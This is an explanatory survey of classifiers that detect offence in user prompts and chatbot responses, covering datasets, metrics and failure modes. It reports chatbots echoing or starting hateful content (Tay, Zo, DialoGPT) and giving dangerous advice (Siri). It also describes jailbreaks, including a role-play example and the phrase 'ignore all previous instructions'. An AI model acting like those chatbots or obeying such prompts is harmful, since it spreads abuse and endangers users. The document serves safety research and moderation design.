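# Detecting offence in what users say to dialogue systems and in what the systems say back

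## Detecting offence on two sides of a conversation

A dialogue system, such as ChatGPT, is software that converses with a person in writing or aloud. Offensive language can come from either side. A user may insult the system or ask it for something cruel, and the system may produce something cruel that nobody asked for. To catch this, developers use classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "offensive" and "not offensive". A classifier can check what the user sends, what the system sends back, or both.

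How much of a dialogue system's output needs checking depends on how the system produces it. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) distinguishes task-oriented systems, which help with a fixed job such as booking a flight, from chatbots, which imitate looser human conversation. A simple booking assistant fills in a form (city, date, airline) by asking questions its developers wrote in advance, so somebody has read every question before a customer sees it. ELIZA also followed rules, but its rules reused the user's words, so it could repeat an insult just as it answered "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". A language model composes each reply afresh, so nobody has read the reply beforehand, and the model may have learned its phrasing from offensive text on the internet. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 because it produced this kind of output,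 and *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names a class of failure after Tay.

### Two places to put a classifier

The person sends a user message, called a "prompt" when the system is a language model, and the system sends back a response. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple arrangement that checks both the message and the response.

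A classifier checks each user message for offence. If it flags the message, the system replies with either a noncommittal stock sentence or an offer to talk about something else, with the new topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. Otherwise, the language model writes a response, which the classifier also checks. If it flags the response, the system sends the user the same kind of substitute instead. The system then adds the substitute to the conversation record so that the model can follow on from it at the next turn.

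A dialogue system can check for offence before or after it generates a response. Before generation, the classifier has only the user's message and any earlier conversation, so it can only predict whether the response will be offensive. Blocking the message at this point saves the computation needed to write a response. After generation, the classifier can read the message and response together, but if the response fails the check, the computation spent on it is wasted. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two checks as functions of the prompt *p* alone and of the prompt and response pair (*p*, *r*). The paper also tests an intermediate check, which reads the response while the model is still writing it.

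As well as using classifiers, Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot to give safe replies by itself, partly because anyone who runs a published model can remove a separate safety layer. A separate classifier has the practical advantage that developers can improve it without changing the chatbot, but it must be accurate. Xu and colleagues point out that a classifier spoils the conversation if it flags too many innocent sentences and lets toxic language through if it flags too few sentences.

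### What "offensive" and "unsafe" cover

Researchers have not agreed on a term for what these classifiers detect. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes that they have labelled effectively the same data "toxic", "hateful", "abusive" and "offensive". Dinan and colleagues use "offensive content" as an umbrella term that includes toxicity, hate speech and abusive language. Here, "offensive language" has the same broad sense and also covers harassment.

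What counts as offensive language depends on the definition. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces several definitions that researchers have given to annotators, the people who label example texts. The definition from OLID, a widely used collection of social media posts, covers insults, threats and any profanity, whether the insults and threats are veiled or direct. Opinions and criticism are acceptable if they contain none of these. A definition written for online games also covers insults and threats, along with any message that harms reasonable enjoyment of the game, but it has no specific rule against swearing. A message in which a player swears at his own bad luck is therefore offensive under the first definition and quite possibly not under the second. A classifier trained on labels from one definition can score poorly on a test that uses the other, even if it still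 applies the definition it learned just as well.

"Unsafe" is a broader term than "offensive". A polite reply that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is unsafe without being offensive. The annotation guideline in *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of language models in 12 Indic languages, applies the "unsafe" label to responses that are harmful, offensive, biased, manipulative or misleading. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a guard model, a language model that classifies both prompts and responses, with six categories of unsafe content. The category for violence and hate covers slurs and hateful statements. The others cover sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and the planning of crimes, and a polite text can fall under any of them. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, widen the scope further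 to include leaks of private information and the expression of controversial opinions, and acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what "harmful" means.

What both words mean also depends on who is reading. *D3CODE* (2024) collected judgements of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries, and the paper attributes their wide disagreement to their moral values and the norms of their societies. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions and pictures that are harmless separately but not when combined in a particular place. Packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore, so advice to pack one can be unsafe there. In Chinese, the phrase for giving someone a clock sounds almost like the phrase for attending a funeral, and the gift is taboo. A reply that recommends a clock is therefore safe but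 culturally inappropriate, and Parrish and colleagues record those as two separate judgements.

Members of an affected community can disagree about what is offensive. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge social media posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Reclaimed slurs are words that began as insults to a group and that some of its members now use with pride or affection. Agreement within the three sets of annotators ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Knowing who wrote the post barely helped, since agreement on whether to report it as hate speech was 0.18 if the author belonged to the group and 0.15 if not. The sample is small and was recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not generalise, but such low agreement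 suggests that asking "the community" is unlikely to produce one correct label.

### Four short exchanges

Four invented exchanges show how one side of a conversation can be offensive when the other is not. They use two user messages, each paired with two different responses.

| Exchange | User message | System response | User message is | Response is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "What are people in the next town like?" | "Much like people here. Their market is worth a visit." | harmless | safe |
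| B | "What are people in the next town like?" | "They are all stupid." | harmless | unsafe |
| C | "People in the next town are all stupid." | "Calling a whole town stupid isn't fair." | harmful | safe |
| D | "People in the next town are all stupid." | "I agree with you!" | harmful | unsafe |

The fourth column records prompt harmfulness, meaning whether the user's message asks for or contains something harmful, regardless of the response. The last column records response harmfulness, meaning whether the response is harmful when read as a reply to that message.

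A classifier that reads only the user message must return the same verdict on A and B, because the message is identical in both, and the same is true of C and D. Improving the classifier cannot help, because the difference is in the response, which it never sees. A classifier that reads only the response does well on B, where the insult is explicit. It may well misjudge C, where the system repeats the word "stupid" to object to it, and it has no way to detect the offence in D, because "I agree with you!" is harmless without the user message. Dinan et al. and Deng et al. both use this sentence to show that a response can be harmless alone and unsafe in context.

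Both halves of the table have more realistic examples. In Inan and colleagues' example of a harmless question with an unsafe answer, someone asks how to buy a tiger in America and the system suggests stealing one from a zoo. Mishra and colleagues give two models the same harmful request, for a way into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and show one declining and the other starting to give instructions. Their rule for labelling a response is narrower than the table's, because they count a response as harmful if it complies with a malicious intent. The user in B had no such intent, so read literally, their rule would not label the response harmful, whereas under the *IndicSafe* guideline it would be unsafe because it is offensive.

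### How to read the scores

Researchers evaluate a classifier by comparing its output with labels they treat as correct, usually from human annotators. Suppose a classifier is given 1,000 messages, of which 100 are offensive. It flags 120, and 80 of those are offensive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not offensive | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

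Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly offensive: 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the pair when they differ a lot:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here. This classifier is 94% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 messages are inoffensive.

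Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are offensive. About 3.6% of the responses in the collection that Mishra and colleagues assembled are harmful. At that rate, 1,000 messages would include 36 offensive ones. If the classifier still catches 80% of the offensive messages and wrongly flags 40 in every 900 innocent ones, it will catch about 29 and wrongly flag about 43. The same classifier's precision therefore drops from 67% to 40%.

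Many classifiers give each text a score and flag those above a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises this trade-off over all possible thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one scores the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.10 would therefore be worthless in the first example above but respectable where one message in a thousand is offensive. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, 3.56% of the responses were harmful. A later version of Llama Guard, without extra training, scored 0.037 at predicting which ones from the prompt alone, about the same as random guessing.

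Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree once one has subtracted the agreement that chance would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula, in which *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table above, the classifier and the correct labels agree on 94% of messages, but random flagging at the same rates would produce about 80% agreement because both leave most messages unflagged, so kappa is 0.69. Similarly, two human annotators who labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs for Mishra and colleagues agreed on almost 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.66.

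### One task or two

Xu and colleagues use the same classifier to check both user messages and system responses. This makes sense if an insult is equally rude from either side, as "all stupid" is in the response of exchange B and the user message of exchange C. Dinan and colleagues judged in 2021 that most work on dialogue systems dealt with the user's side. In 2023, Inan and colleagues called checking the two sides "arguably two distinct tasks", because users generally ask for things and systems generally provide them. Yet their Llama Guard uses a single model for both tasks, with only a small change in the wording of its instructions.

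More recent work formally separates judging the user's message from judging the system's response. The instructions in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) require a verdict on each, and *GLiGuard* (2026) reports separate F1 scores for prompts and responses. Separate scores don't show whether these are different tasks, since they could come from one skill applied to two sets of text. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test built around South-East Asian languages and cultures, annotators agreed less often about responses than about prompts. This hints at a real difference between the tasks, though the cultural material may account for some of the gap.

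## Three kinds of offensive user message

In exchanges C and D, the user insults the people of the next town. The same user could have insulted the system instead, or asked it to write the insult. All three messages are offensive in the broad sense, but they have different targets, and the user wants a different response to each.

Directed hostility is an insult, a threat or harassment that a user aims at the system, such as "You are useless". Offensive talk about third parties attacks somebody outside the conversation, as in "People in the next town are all stupid". Solicitation is a request for the system to produce offensive or harmful content, such as "Write a joke about how stupid people in the next town are". One message can belong to two of these kinds, for example if a user calls the system useless and also demands the joke.

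Jailbreaks fit this division less neatly. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model ignore its safety rules, for instance by ordering it to forget its earlier instructions. It pressures the system but may not insult it. It is closest to solicitation, because the user usually wants something that the system would otherwise refuse to write.

### Quotation, role-play, translation and politeness

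Suppose a user writes, "My brother called me a worthless idiot. How should I answer him?" The user is quoting an insult without insulting anyone. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could tell the two apart. They paired hateful statements with replies in which human experts repeated part of the statement to reject it. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. When they asked it instead whether each reply was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9%. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google, wrongly flagged 20%. Those models are old now, but any detector that relies on the presence of a hateful phrase will make the same mistake.

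In role-play, the user speaks as somebody else. A user who is writing a story with the system may have a villain say "I will destroy you" to the system's character. The sentence is a threat in the second person, but it isn't directed hostility because the user isn't threatening the system. It may still be solicitation if the user wants the system to write something offensive next, such as a racist speech for the villain. Some users adopt the fiction only to disguise such a request. One of the jailbreaks reproduced in *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tells the model that it is the real Stephen King and can swear whenever it likes.

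A request for a translation can bring hateful text into the conversation even if the user didn't write any of it. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, distinguish the harmless task from the content that the user supplies with it. When they asked nine language models to translate harmful texts, 51% of the texts led to a harmful output on average. A faithful translation can count as harmful by this measure. Read literally, the request is solicitation, because the user is asking for hateful text in another language. But someone who found a hateful leaflet in their letterbox and wants to understand it might send the same message as someone who wants to distribute it abroad, so a classifier that reads only the message can't tell them apart.

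A polite request for a racist joke is hard for a simple detector to catch, though easier for a person. "Could you tell me a joke about why immigrants are lazy? Thank you!" contains no swearing or hostility to the system, but it is plainly solicitation. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) includes a sample harassment policy under which a model refuses to write an insult about a protected group, however the user phrases the request. The same policy lets the model help a user discuss hate speech academically, even if the user's wording is hateful, and suggests asking about the purpose when it is unclear.

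Conversely, a hostile message can contain a legitimate request, as in "Fix this code, you stupid machine." *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) builds a test from such conversations, in which the user keeps abusing the assistant while asking for ordinary help with coding, facts, planning or writing. So rude words don't reliably show whether the user is attacking the system or whether the request is harmful.

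### Keyword lists and the first trained detectors

Early detectors for dialogue systems searched for words on a list, and Dinan and colleagues found in 2021 that most work on the problem still relied on keywords. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) applied this method to 360,000 conversations from a competition in which university teams built chatbots for American customers. On 1,000 dialogues that they checked by hand, their profanity filter had a precision of 88% and a recall of 78%. They estimated that about 4% of the conversations included sexually explicit user messages. They studied this because they worried that people who get used to harassing a machine may treat other people the same way.

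A list of words can't show whom an insult targets, because "idiot" appears in both "He's an idiot" and "You are an idiot". *Alana v2* (Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2018) describes a chatbot whose developers trained a detector so that it would react to the second sentence and let the first one pass. Dinan and colleagues call the detector a support vector machine (SVM), a method that separates two classes of examples with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The developers call it "embedding-based", meaning that it represents words as lists of numbers that reflect how people use them. Both descriptions can be true, since an SVM can work on such numbers.

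The detector missed most offensive messages but was usually right about those it flagged. For generally offensive messages, its precision was 84% and its recall 18%. For sexual messages and hate speech, its precision was 100% and its recall 5%. The developers preferred missing offensive messages to making false accusations, which confuse users and may drive them away. The training data may also have contributed to the low recall. The developers hand-labelled 4,050 messages that a keyword filter had picked out and automatically labelled the remaining 78,000 or so as innocent. Any abuse that the filter missed was therefore labelled as acceptable in the training data.

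Later detectors learned from more varied material, including messages that crowd workers wrote to fool them. But for several years researchers had little idea how much abuse there was to detect. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) puts it at 5 to 30% of user utterances and cites *#MeToo* for the range. That range isn't in *#MeToo*, which gives the 4% above and an earlier finding that 11% of chatbot interactions were about "hard-core sex". It more likely comes from a follow-up to *#MeToo* by the same two researchers, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), which reports abuse in about 5% of a corpus of 600,000 conversations and cites earlier figures of 11% and 30%.

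These numbers measure different things. The 5% comes from a keyword search, which misses abuse and flags innocent messages, and the 11% apparently counts sexual topics rather than insults. A share of conversations also can't be compared directly with a share of utterances, since one insult in a conversation of 20 messages makes the whole conversation count as abusive. The range of 5 to 30% is better read as a list of results from different chatbots and methods than as an estimate with a margin of error.

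### ConvAbuse: real abuse of three chatbots

For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected real user messages to three systems. The first was Alana v2, the social chatbot described above, which spoke with a female voice. The second was CarbonBot, a Facebook Messenger assistant that tried to sell users carbon offsets for their flights. The third was a version of ELIZA that ran on a Slovenian research institute's website; its conversations date from 2002 to 2007. The collection has 6,837 examples and 20,710 ratings.

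Eight gender studies students rated the examples, with at least three rating each one. They saw the message, the system's previous turn and one earlier turn from each side. They rated the message's severity from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (strongly abusive, such as inciting violence), and recorded the type of abuse, how explicit it was and whether it targeted the system, another individual or a group. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.69 on whether a message was abusive but only 0.26 on whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. The annotators disagreed about exclamations such as "wtf", which can express anger at the system or just surprise.

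About 20% of the ratings were abusive, but that isn't a base rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many Alana v2 and ELIZA conversations that contained offensive keywords. They labelled everything from CarbonBot, so of the three systems' rates, only CarbonBot's 6.7% reflects ordinary traffic.

In *ConvAbuse*, 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself. In OLID, the collection of social media posts mentioned earlier, only 47% of the offensive posts addressed the person being spoken to, and the rest attacked other people or groups. More than half of the abuse in *ConvAbuse* was sexist or sexual. Annotators marked about 40% as sexual harassment and 19% as sexism, with some overlap. Attacks on the system's intelligence made up another 12%. Racism was rare and mostly targeted third parties. Alana v2 received significantly more sexual harassment than the other two systems. Its female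 voice may not fully explain the difference, because it was also the only system people spoke to aloud.

The researchers then tested several detectors and scored them with macro-F1, which averages the F1 for abusive messages with the F1 for harmless ones. This measure inflates the scores of detectors that flag too few messages, and one that flagged none would still score about 45 here.

| Detector | Macro-F1 |
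|---|---|
| Keyword list | 55 |
| Perspective | 74 |
| SVM trained on *ConvAbuse* | 84 |
| BERT trained on *ConvAbuse* | 89 |
| BERT trained on OLID | 38 |
| BERT trained on Wikipedia comments | 88 |
| BERT trained on fewer Wikipedia comments | 84 |

BERT is an early language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. Training it on tweets failed, which fits the view that people abuse chatbots differently from how they abuse each other. But training it on Wikipedia comments worked almost as well as training it on *ConvAbuse* when the full set of comments was used, which was about 40 times larger than any other training set. With a similar amount of data, training on *ConvAbuse* scored about five points higher. A detector of insults to chatbots can therefore learn a good deal from insults between people, given enough examples.

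Showing BERT the system's previous turn made no difference to its score, and showing it more of the conversation slightly lowered it. Most insults to a chatbot are evidently recognisable without context, unlike "I agree with you!" in exchange D. BERT did much worse when it had to identify the target of the abuse, with a macro-F1 of 33 against 22 for random guessing. Nearly all the abuse targeted the system, so BERT had few examples of other targets. Still, BERT was the best detector of abuse in this test, and it couldn't reliably separate directed hostility from offensive talk about third parties.

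### ToxicChat: real prompts to a language model

People ask language models for things more often than they asked earlier chatbots, so more of the offensive material is solicitation. Lin and colleagues collected prompts from the public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on a language model, between 30 March and 12 April 2023, keeping only the first message of each conversation. *ToxicChat* contains 10,166 of these messages, of which 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

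Four of the researchers labelled the messages using OLID's definition of offensive language. In a trial on 720 messages they agreed 96% of the time, but mostly about harmless messages, since so few were toxic. To save work, they then used Perspective to screen part of the collection and treated messages with very low scores as harmless without reading them. In the trial this would have missed one toxic message in 48. Two people read each of the remaining messages and discussed any disagreement. The researchers also used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had missed.

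*ToxicChat* tested existing detectors on the messages that people had labelled, and also trained copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on various collections, including its own. F1 here measures only how well a detector identifies toxic messages, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84% | 12% | 21% | 11% |
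| Perspective | 91% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| HateBERT | 6% | 77% | 12% | 61% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 76% | 22% | 35% | 8% |
| RoBERTa trained on *ConvAbuse* | 60% | 47% | 52% | 32% |
| RoBERTa trained on *ToxicChat* | 76% | 69% | 72% | 84% |

Developers had trained all four ready-made detectors largely on online posts and comments. Perspective missed 97% of the toxic prompts. HateBERT caught most of them, but about 15 of every 16 prompts it flagged were harmless. *ConvAbuse* was the most useful of the six outside collections for training, but RoBERTa still scored 20 points lower when trained on it than when trained on *ToxicChat*.

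Some of this gap comes from the test itself. Lin and colleagues used the thresholds that each provider recommended, and lower ones would have raised recall. They found that higher scores from Perspective and OpenAI generally went with more toxic messages, but no threshold cleanly separated toxic messages from harmless ones. The best-performing RoBERTa also had the advantage of training on prompts sent to the same chatbot in the same fortnight as the test prompts, and labelled by the same four people.

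Adding Vicuna's reply to the prompt raised F1 only from 72.1% to 72.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reply alone gave an F1 of 63.3%. The researchers had expected the reply to help, since a refusal would be a clue that the prompt was toxic.

Some more recent detectors do better on *ToxicChat*. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83.5% and 84.5% for the two sizes of its guard model, though *ToxicChat* was the hardest of the seven tests of user prompts for both. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores of only 30% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and 26% for Llama Guard 4. The Llama Guard models look for the categories in their own safety policies, so a merely rude prompt may be labelled toxic in *ToxicChat* but fall outside those categories. The scores don't show how much of the gap this explains, because *ToxicChat* marks jailbreaks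 separately but puts insults to the system, insults to others and requests for offensive text under one label.

### Moderation flags and attacks on the system

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) measures how misleading that one label can be, using 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, which contain about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations come from April to August 2023, on the Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models and compare their answers.

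Zeng and colleagues divide mistreatment of the system into hostility, coercion such as jailbreaks, and solicitation of harmful content. They treat offensive talk about third parties as a false alarm and give it no category. They class pressure for sexual content as solicitation, whereas Cercas Curry and Rieser, in *#MeToo*, counted sexual demands as harassment of the chatbot. Both readings are reasonable, because a user who tells a chatbot to talk dirty is both harassing it and asking for sexual text.

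They compared two detectors. The first was a lexicon of word patterns designed to match hostility or pressure aimed at the system, such as "you are useless" or "ignore all previous instructions". The second was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had already labelled each message in the collection. They used its harassment and hate labels, which mark toxic text regardless of whom it targets. The following counts come from the paper's totals.

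| | Moderation flags harassment or hate | No such flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon flags | 3,240 | 28,515 | 31,755 |
| Lexicon does not flag | 13,244 | 1,453,474 | 1,466,718 |
| Total | 16,484 | 1,481,989 | 1,498,473 |

The detectors gave the same label to 97% of messages, nearly all of them unflagged, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.12. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues examined 223 of the messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged. Only 18 (8.1%) attacked the system. Most of the others asked it for toxic text, such as a racist story, or used a template that told it to speak as a member of some group and say something toxic. The lexicon caught jailbreaks that the moderation classifier missed because they contained no toxic words.

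The lexicon was also often wrong. The researchers had a Claude model judge a sample of its matches. A match counted as correct only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the system, so quotations, role-play and translation requests counted as false alarms. By this standard, the lexicon's precision was 82% for jailbreaks and 73% for sexual pressure, but 30% for insults, 12% for profanity and 1% for hatred of particular groups. Its patterns for demanding speech matched harmless prompts that asked for a "yes or no" answer.

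The researchers used these checks to correct the overall count. They estimated that 39.5% of the messages flagged only by the lexicon were genuine, along with 35.0% of those flagged by both detectors and 8.1% of those flagged only by moderation:

28,515 × 0.395 + 3,240 × 0.350 + 13,244 × 0.081 ≈ 13,470

That is 0.90% of all user messages, down from 3.00% before the correction. The corrected rate covers mistreatment more broadly than directed hostility, since it includes jailbreaks and pressure for sexual content. Multiplying the lexicon's rates for profanity, insults, threats and group hatred by their precision gives only about 0.13% of messages.

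#### First messages and later ones

Jailbreaks tend to come at the start of a conversation and insults later on. The lexicon flagged coercion, which includes jailbreaks and aggressive demands, in 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones, and the rate had risen only part of the way back by the twelfth. Hostile language rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth ones. It also rose within conversations that had at least 12 user messages, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, so the increase isn't just due to hostile users talking for longer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that many users arrive with a jailbreak ready, while insults build up as people get frustrated.

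They also asked whether some models provoke more hostility than others. The share of first messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% for one model to 7.03% for another, and a model can't have provoked a message sent before its first reply. After the model had replied, the range was narrower, from 0.34% to 2.26%. The researchers infer that the large differences between models come mostly from who uses them and what those people want. That seems right, but "hostility" is a misleading name for what they measured. In their own checks, only about 13% of these moderation flags marked an attack on the system, so the comparison probably reflects which models people ask for toxic text more than which models they attack.

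#### Apologies

A user's next message was more likely to be hostile if the system had just apologised. The lexicon flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others. After the researchers allowed for refusals, the length of the reply and the position in the conversation, the odds of a flag were still 1.56 times as high after an apology. Much of this difference arose because hostile users tend to stay hostile, and allowing for that as well lowered the ratio to 1.25. The pattern appeared in 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

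Models that apologised more often nevertheless received less hostility after their replies. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent apologies reflect more careful safety training, which makes a model less frustrating to use overall. They suspect that within a conversation, many apologies substitute for help, since 57% of the genuine apologies they checked came with a refusal or without a proper answer. The link between apologies and hostility remained when they left out refusals. But a system also tends to apologise after a mistake, and the mistake could annoy the user even without an apology. The study only observed existing conversations, so it can't show that apologies cause hostility.

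#### How far the figures reach

The 0.90% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for AI assistants in general, because visitors to Chatbot Arena were testing models, often with jailbreaks and sexual requests, and 37% of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones. The precision figures are based mostly on one language model's judgements. One of the researchers rechecked 107 items and usually agreed with the model, but those items covered only profanity, one of the lexicon's eight categories.

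Missed cases are a bigger problem. The same researcher read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (14%). The sample is too small, and came from too few places in the collection, to apply that share to the other 1.4 million unflagged messages. But if even 2% of them contained mistreatment, the true total would be about three times the published estimate. All four cases involved solicitation or pressure through role-play. The estimate is therefore likely to be most incomplete for solicitation, which can be polite and needn't contain any telltale words.

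### What a single "toxic" label hides

Toxic user messages in a log may be requests for toxic text rather than abuse of the system. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that 2.9% of user messages in its collection of chatbot conversations were toxic, but such requests could make up most of a rate like that. Researchers need to label the target of a message to measure how people treat chatbots, and the request to measure how often people try to misuse them.

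The single label is also not enough to determine how the system should respond. Someone who swears at the system while asking for help with a spreadsheet still has a legitimate request, which a filter that blocks all toxic messages would refuse. A filter that looks for rude words would let through a polite request for a racist joke, which the system should refuse. When a user says offensive things about third parties, the main risk is that the system will agree. A developer could set a different rule for each of these cases, but only if the classifier distinguishes between them.

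A single "toxicity" score can hide the fact that a detector is good at finding one kind of offensive message and poor at finding another. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) built a detector for personal insults alone, because it aimed to reply only to those comments on Reddit. Existing models produced too many false alarms, partly because general toxicity models flag many other kinds of comment. The two main collections of user messages to chatbots make such differences hard to see. *ConvAbuse* records the target of abuse but has no separate label for solicitation. *ToxicChat* labels neither the target nor solicitation, though it does mark jailbreaks.

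## What makes a system's response unsafe

Exchanges B and D both end with an unsafe response. In B the system insults the people of the next town without encouragement, and in D it agrees with a user who has insulted them. Dinan and colleagues treat these as separate failures and add a third, in which the system gives dangerous advice to someone who needs help.

### Starting the offence, agreeing with it and giving bad advice

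The "instigator effect" is a failure in which the system itself produces the harmful content. The standard example is Microsoft's Tay, which posted on Twitter that it hated feminists and that they should "all burn in hell". Tay is an imperfect example, because Dinan and colleagues also cite it as a system that users could provoke into offensive replies.

The failure in D is the "yea-sayer effect", in which the system agrees with something harmful the user has said or otherwise responds to it unsuitably. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, because ELIZA echoed its users.

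The "impostor effect" occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a situation where a mistake could injure or kill someone. In a study of voice assistants, a participant told Apple's Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean they could drink until then, and the researchers rated the potential harm as death.

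Only the instigator effect is normally visible in the response alone. Tay's post is offensive whatever came before it, but the notice about a 10 p.m. alarm looks harmless without the question about alcohol, and so does the agreement in D without the insult. A recommendation to take a lethal dose is an exception, because it would look dangerous by itself. Conversely, an early version of the chatbot Alana read out a news article saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which Dinan and colleagues also class as an instigator effect, although it is only a problem if a child is listening.

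The failures also need different remedies. Removing offensive text from the training data can make a system less likely to introduce offensive content, but it doesn't teach the system to recognise a hateful statement or a medical emergency. In *#MeToo*, a chatbot trained on cleaned data produced less offensive text, but its replies to abuse could still be read as flirting, and some were aggressive in return.

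A system may also produce more offensive language if the user is offensive first. Dinan and colleagues gave several chatbots 180 harmless conversations and 180 offensive messages, then checked the replies with a word list, a safety classifier and Perspective. After harmless conversations, 9% of the replies by DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, were flagged by at least one tool, compared with 44% after offensive messages. For the larger of two versions of Facebook's BlenderBot, the figures were 3% and 28%. The tools made mistakes, and the safety classifier flagged BlenderBot for saying it preferred whiskey to wine. But the increase is large, and a test that uses only polite conversation would miss it.

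### Context-sensitive unsafety

The response in exchange D is an example of context-sensitive unsafety, meaning that it is harmless alone but unsafe as a reply to what came before. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the term and applies it only to responses of this kind. If the system had answered the insult in D with "Yes, they're idiots", the response would be unsafe but not context-sensitive, because a classifier could detect the insult without the user's message.

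To catch these cases, a classifier needs the previous message and a label for who said what. If the system had insulted the next town and the user had answered "I agree with you!", the words would be the same, but the unsafe response would be the insult. Speaker labels also matter in Sun and colleagues' example of a system offending its user, in which the user calls the system a troll and it answers "Aren't you?"

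Judging whether a response is safe may also require information about the system's purpose and the expertise it can be expected to have. Sun and colleagues used real medical consultations as candidates for unsafe responses because a general chatbot has no medical qualifications. Under this rule, a correct answer to a medical question is unsafe when it comes from a general chatbot, even if the same answer would be safe from a doctor. Many people would now reject that rule, but a classifier trained on these labels would still mark such answers as unsafe.

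It is hard to tell automatically whether a reply agrees with the user's message, even when that message is available. Dinan and colleagues sent chatbots 510 statements of the form "X are Y", in which X was a social group and Y an unflattering adjective, and measured agreement in three ways. DialoGPT's agreement rate was 76% according to a sentiment analyser that counted positive replies as agreement, 72% according to a safety classifier that read both turns, and 4% according to a check for negative words such as "not". Over half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree, but the check counted them as disagreement because of the "don't".

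Small changes in wording, such as adding "I think" or "usually" to a statement, could also turn BlenderBot's enthusiastic agreement into mild disagreement. A test that words each offensive opinion in only one way can therefore give a misleading result.

### "Malevolent" responses from Twitter

*Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses* (Zhang, Ren and de Rijke, 2020) was one of the first attempts to label bad responses rather than bad user messages, and it covers much more than offensive language. It defines a malevolent response as one that a system generates from negative emotion, inappropriate behaviour or unethical values. It divides malevolence into ten groups and 17 narrower categories, which include threats, obscenity and stereotypes, but also jealousy, arrogance, invasion of privacy and "unconcernedness" ("I'm not interested at all"). Zhang and colleagues wanted broad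 categories because a definition of hate speech would miss some of Tay's output, such as a post about smoking cannabis in front of the police.

Thirty chatbot users rated each of the 17 categories of unsafe response. For every category, they agreed that such a response would make them want to end the conversation and stop using the system. This supports the choice of categories, although the participants judged descriptions and examples rather than talking to a chatbot that behaved this way.

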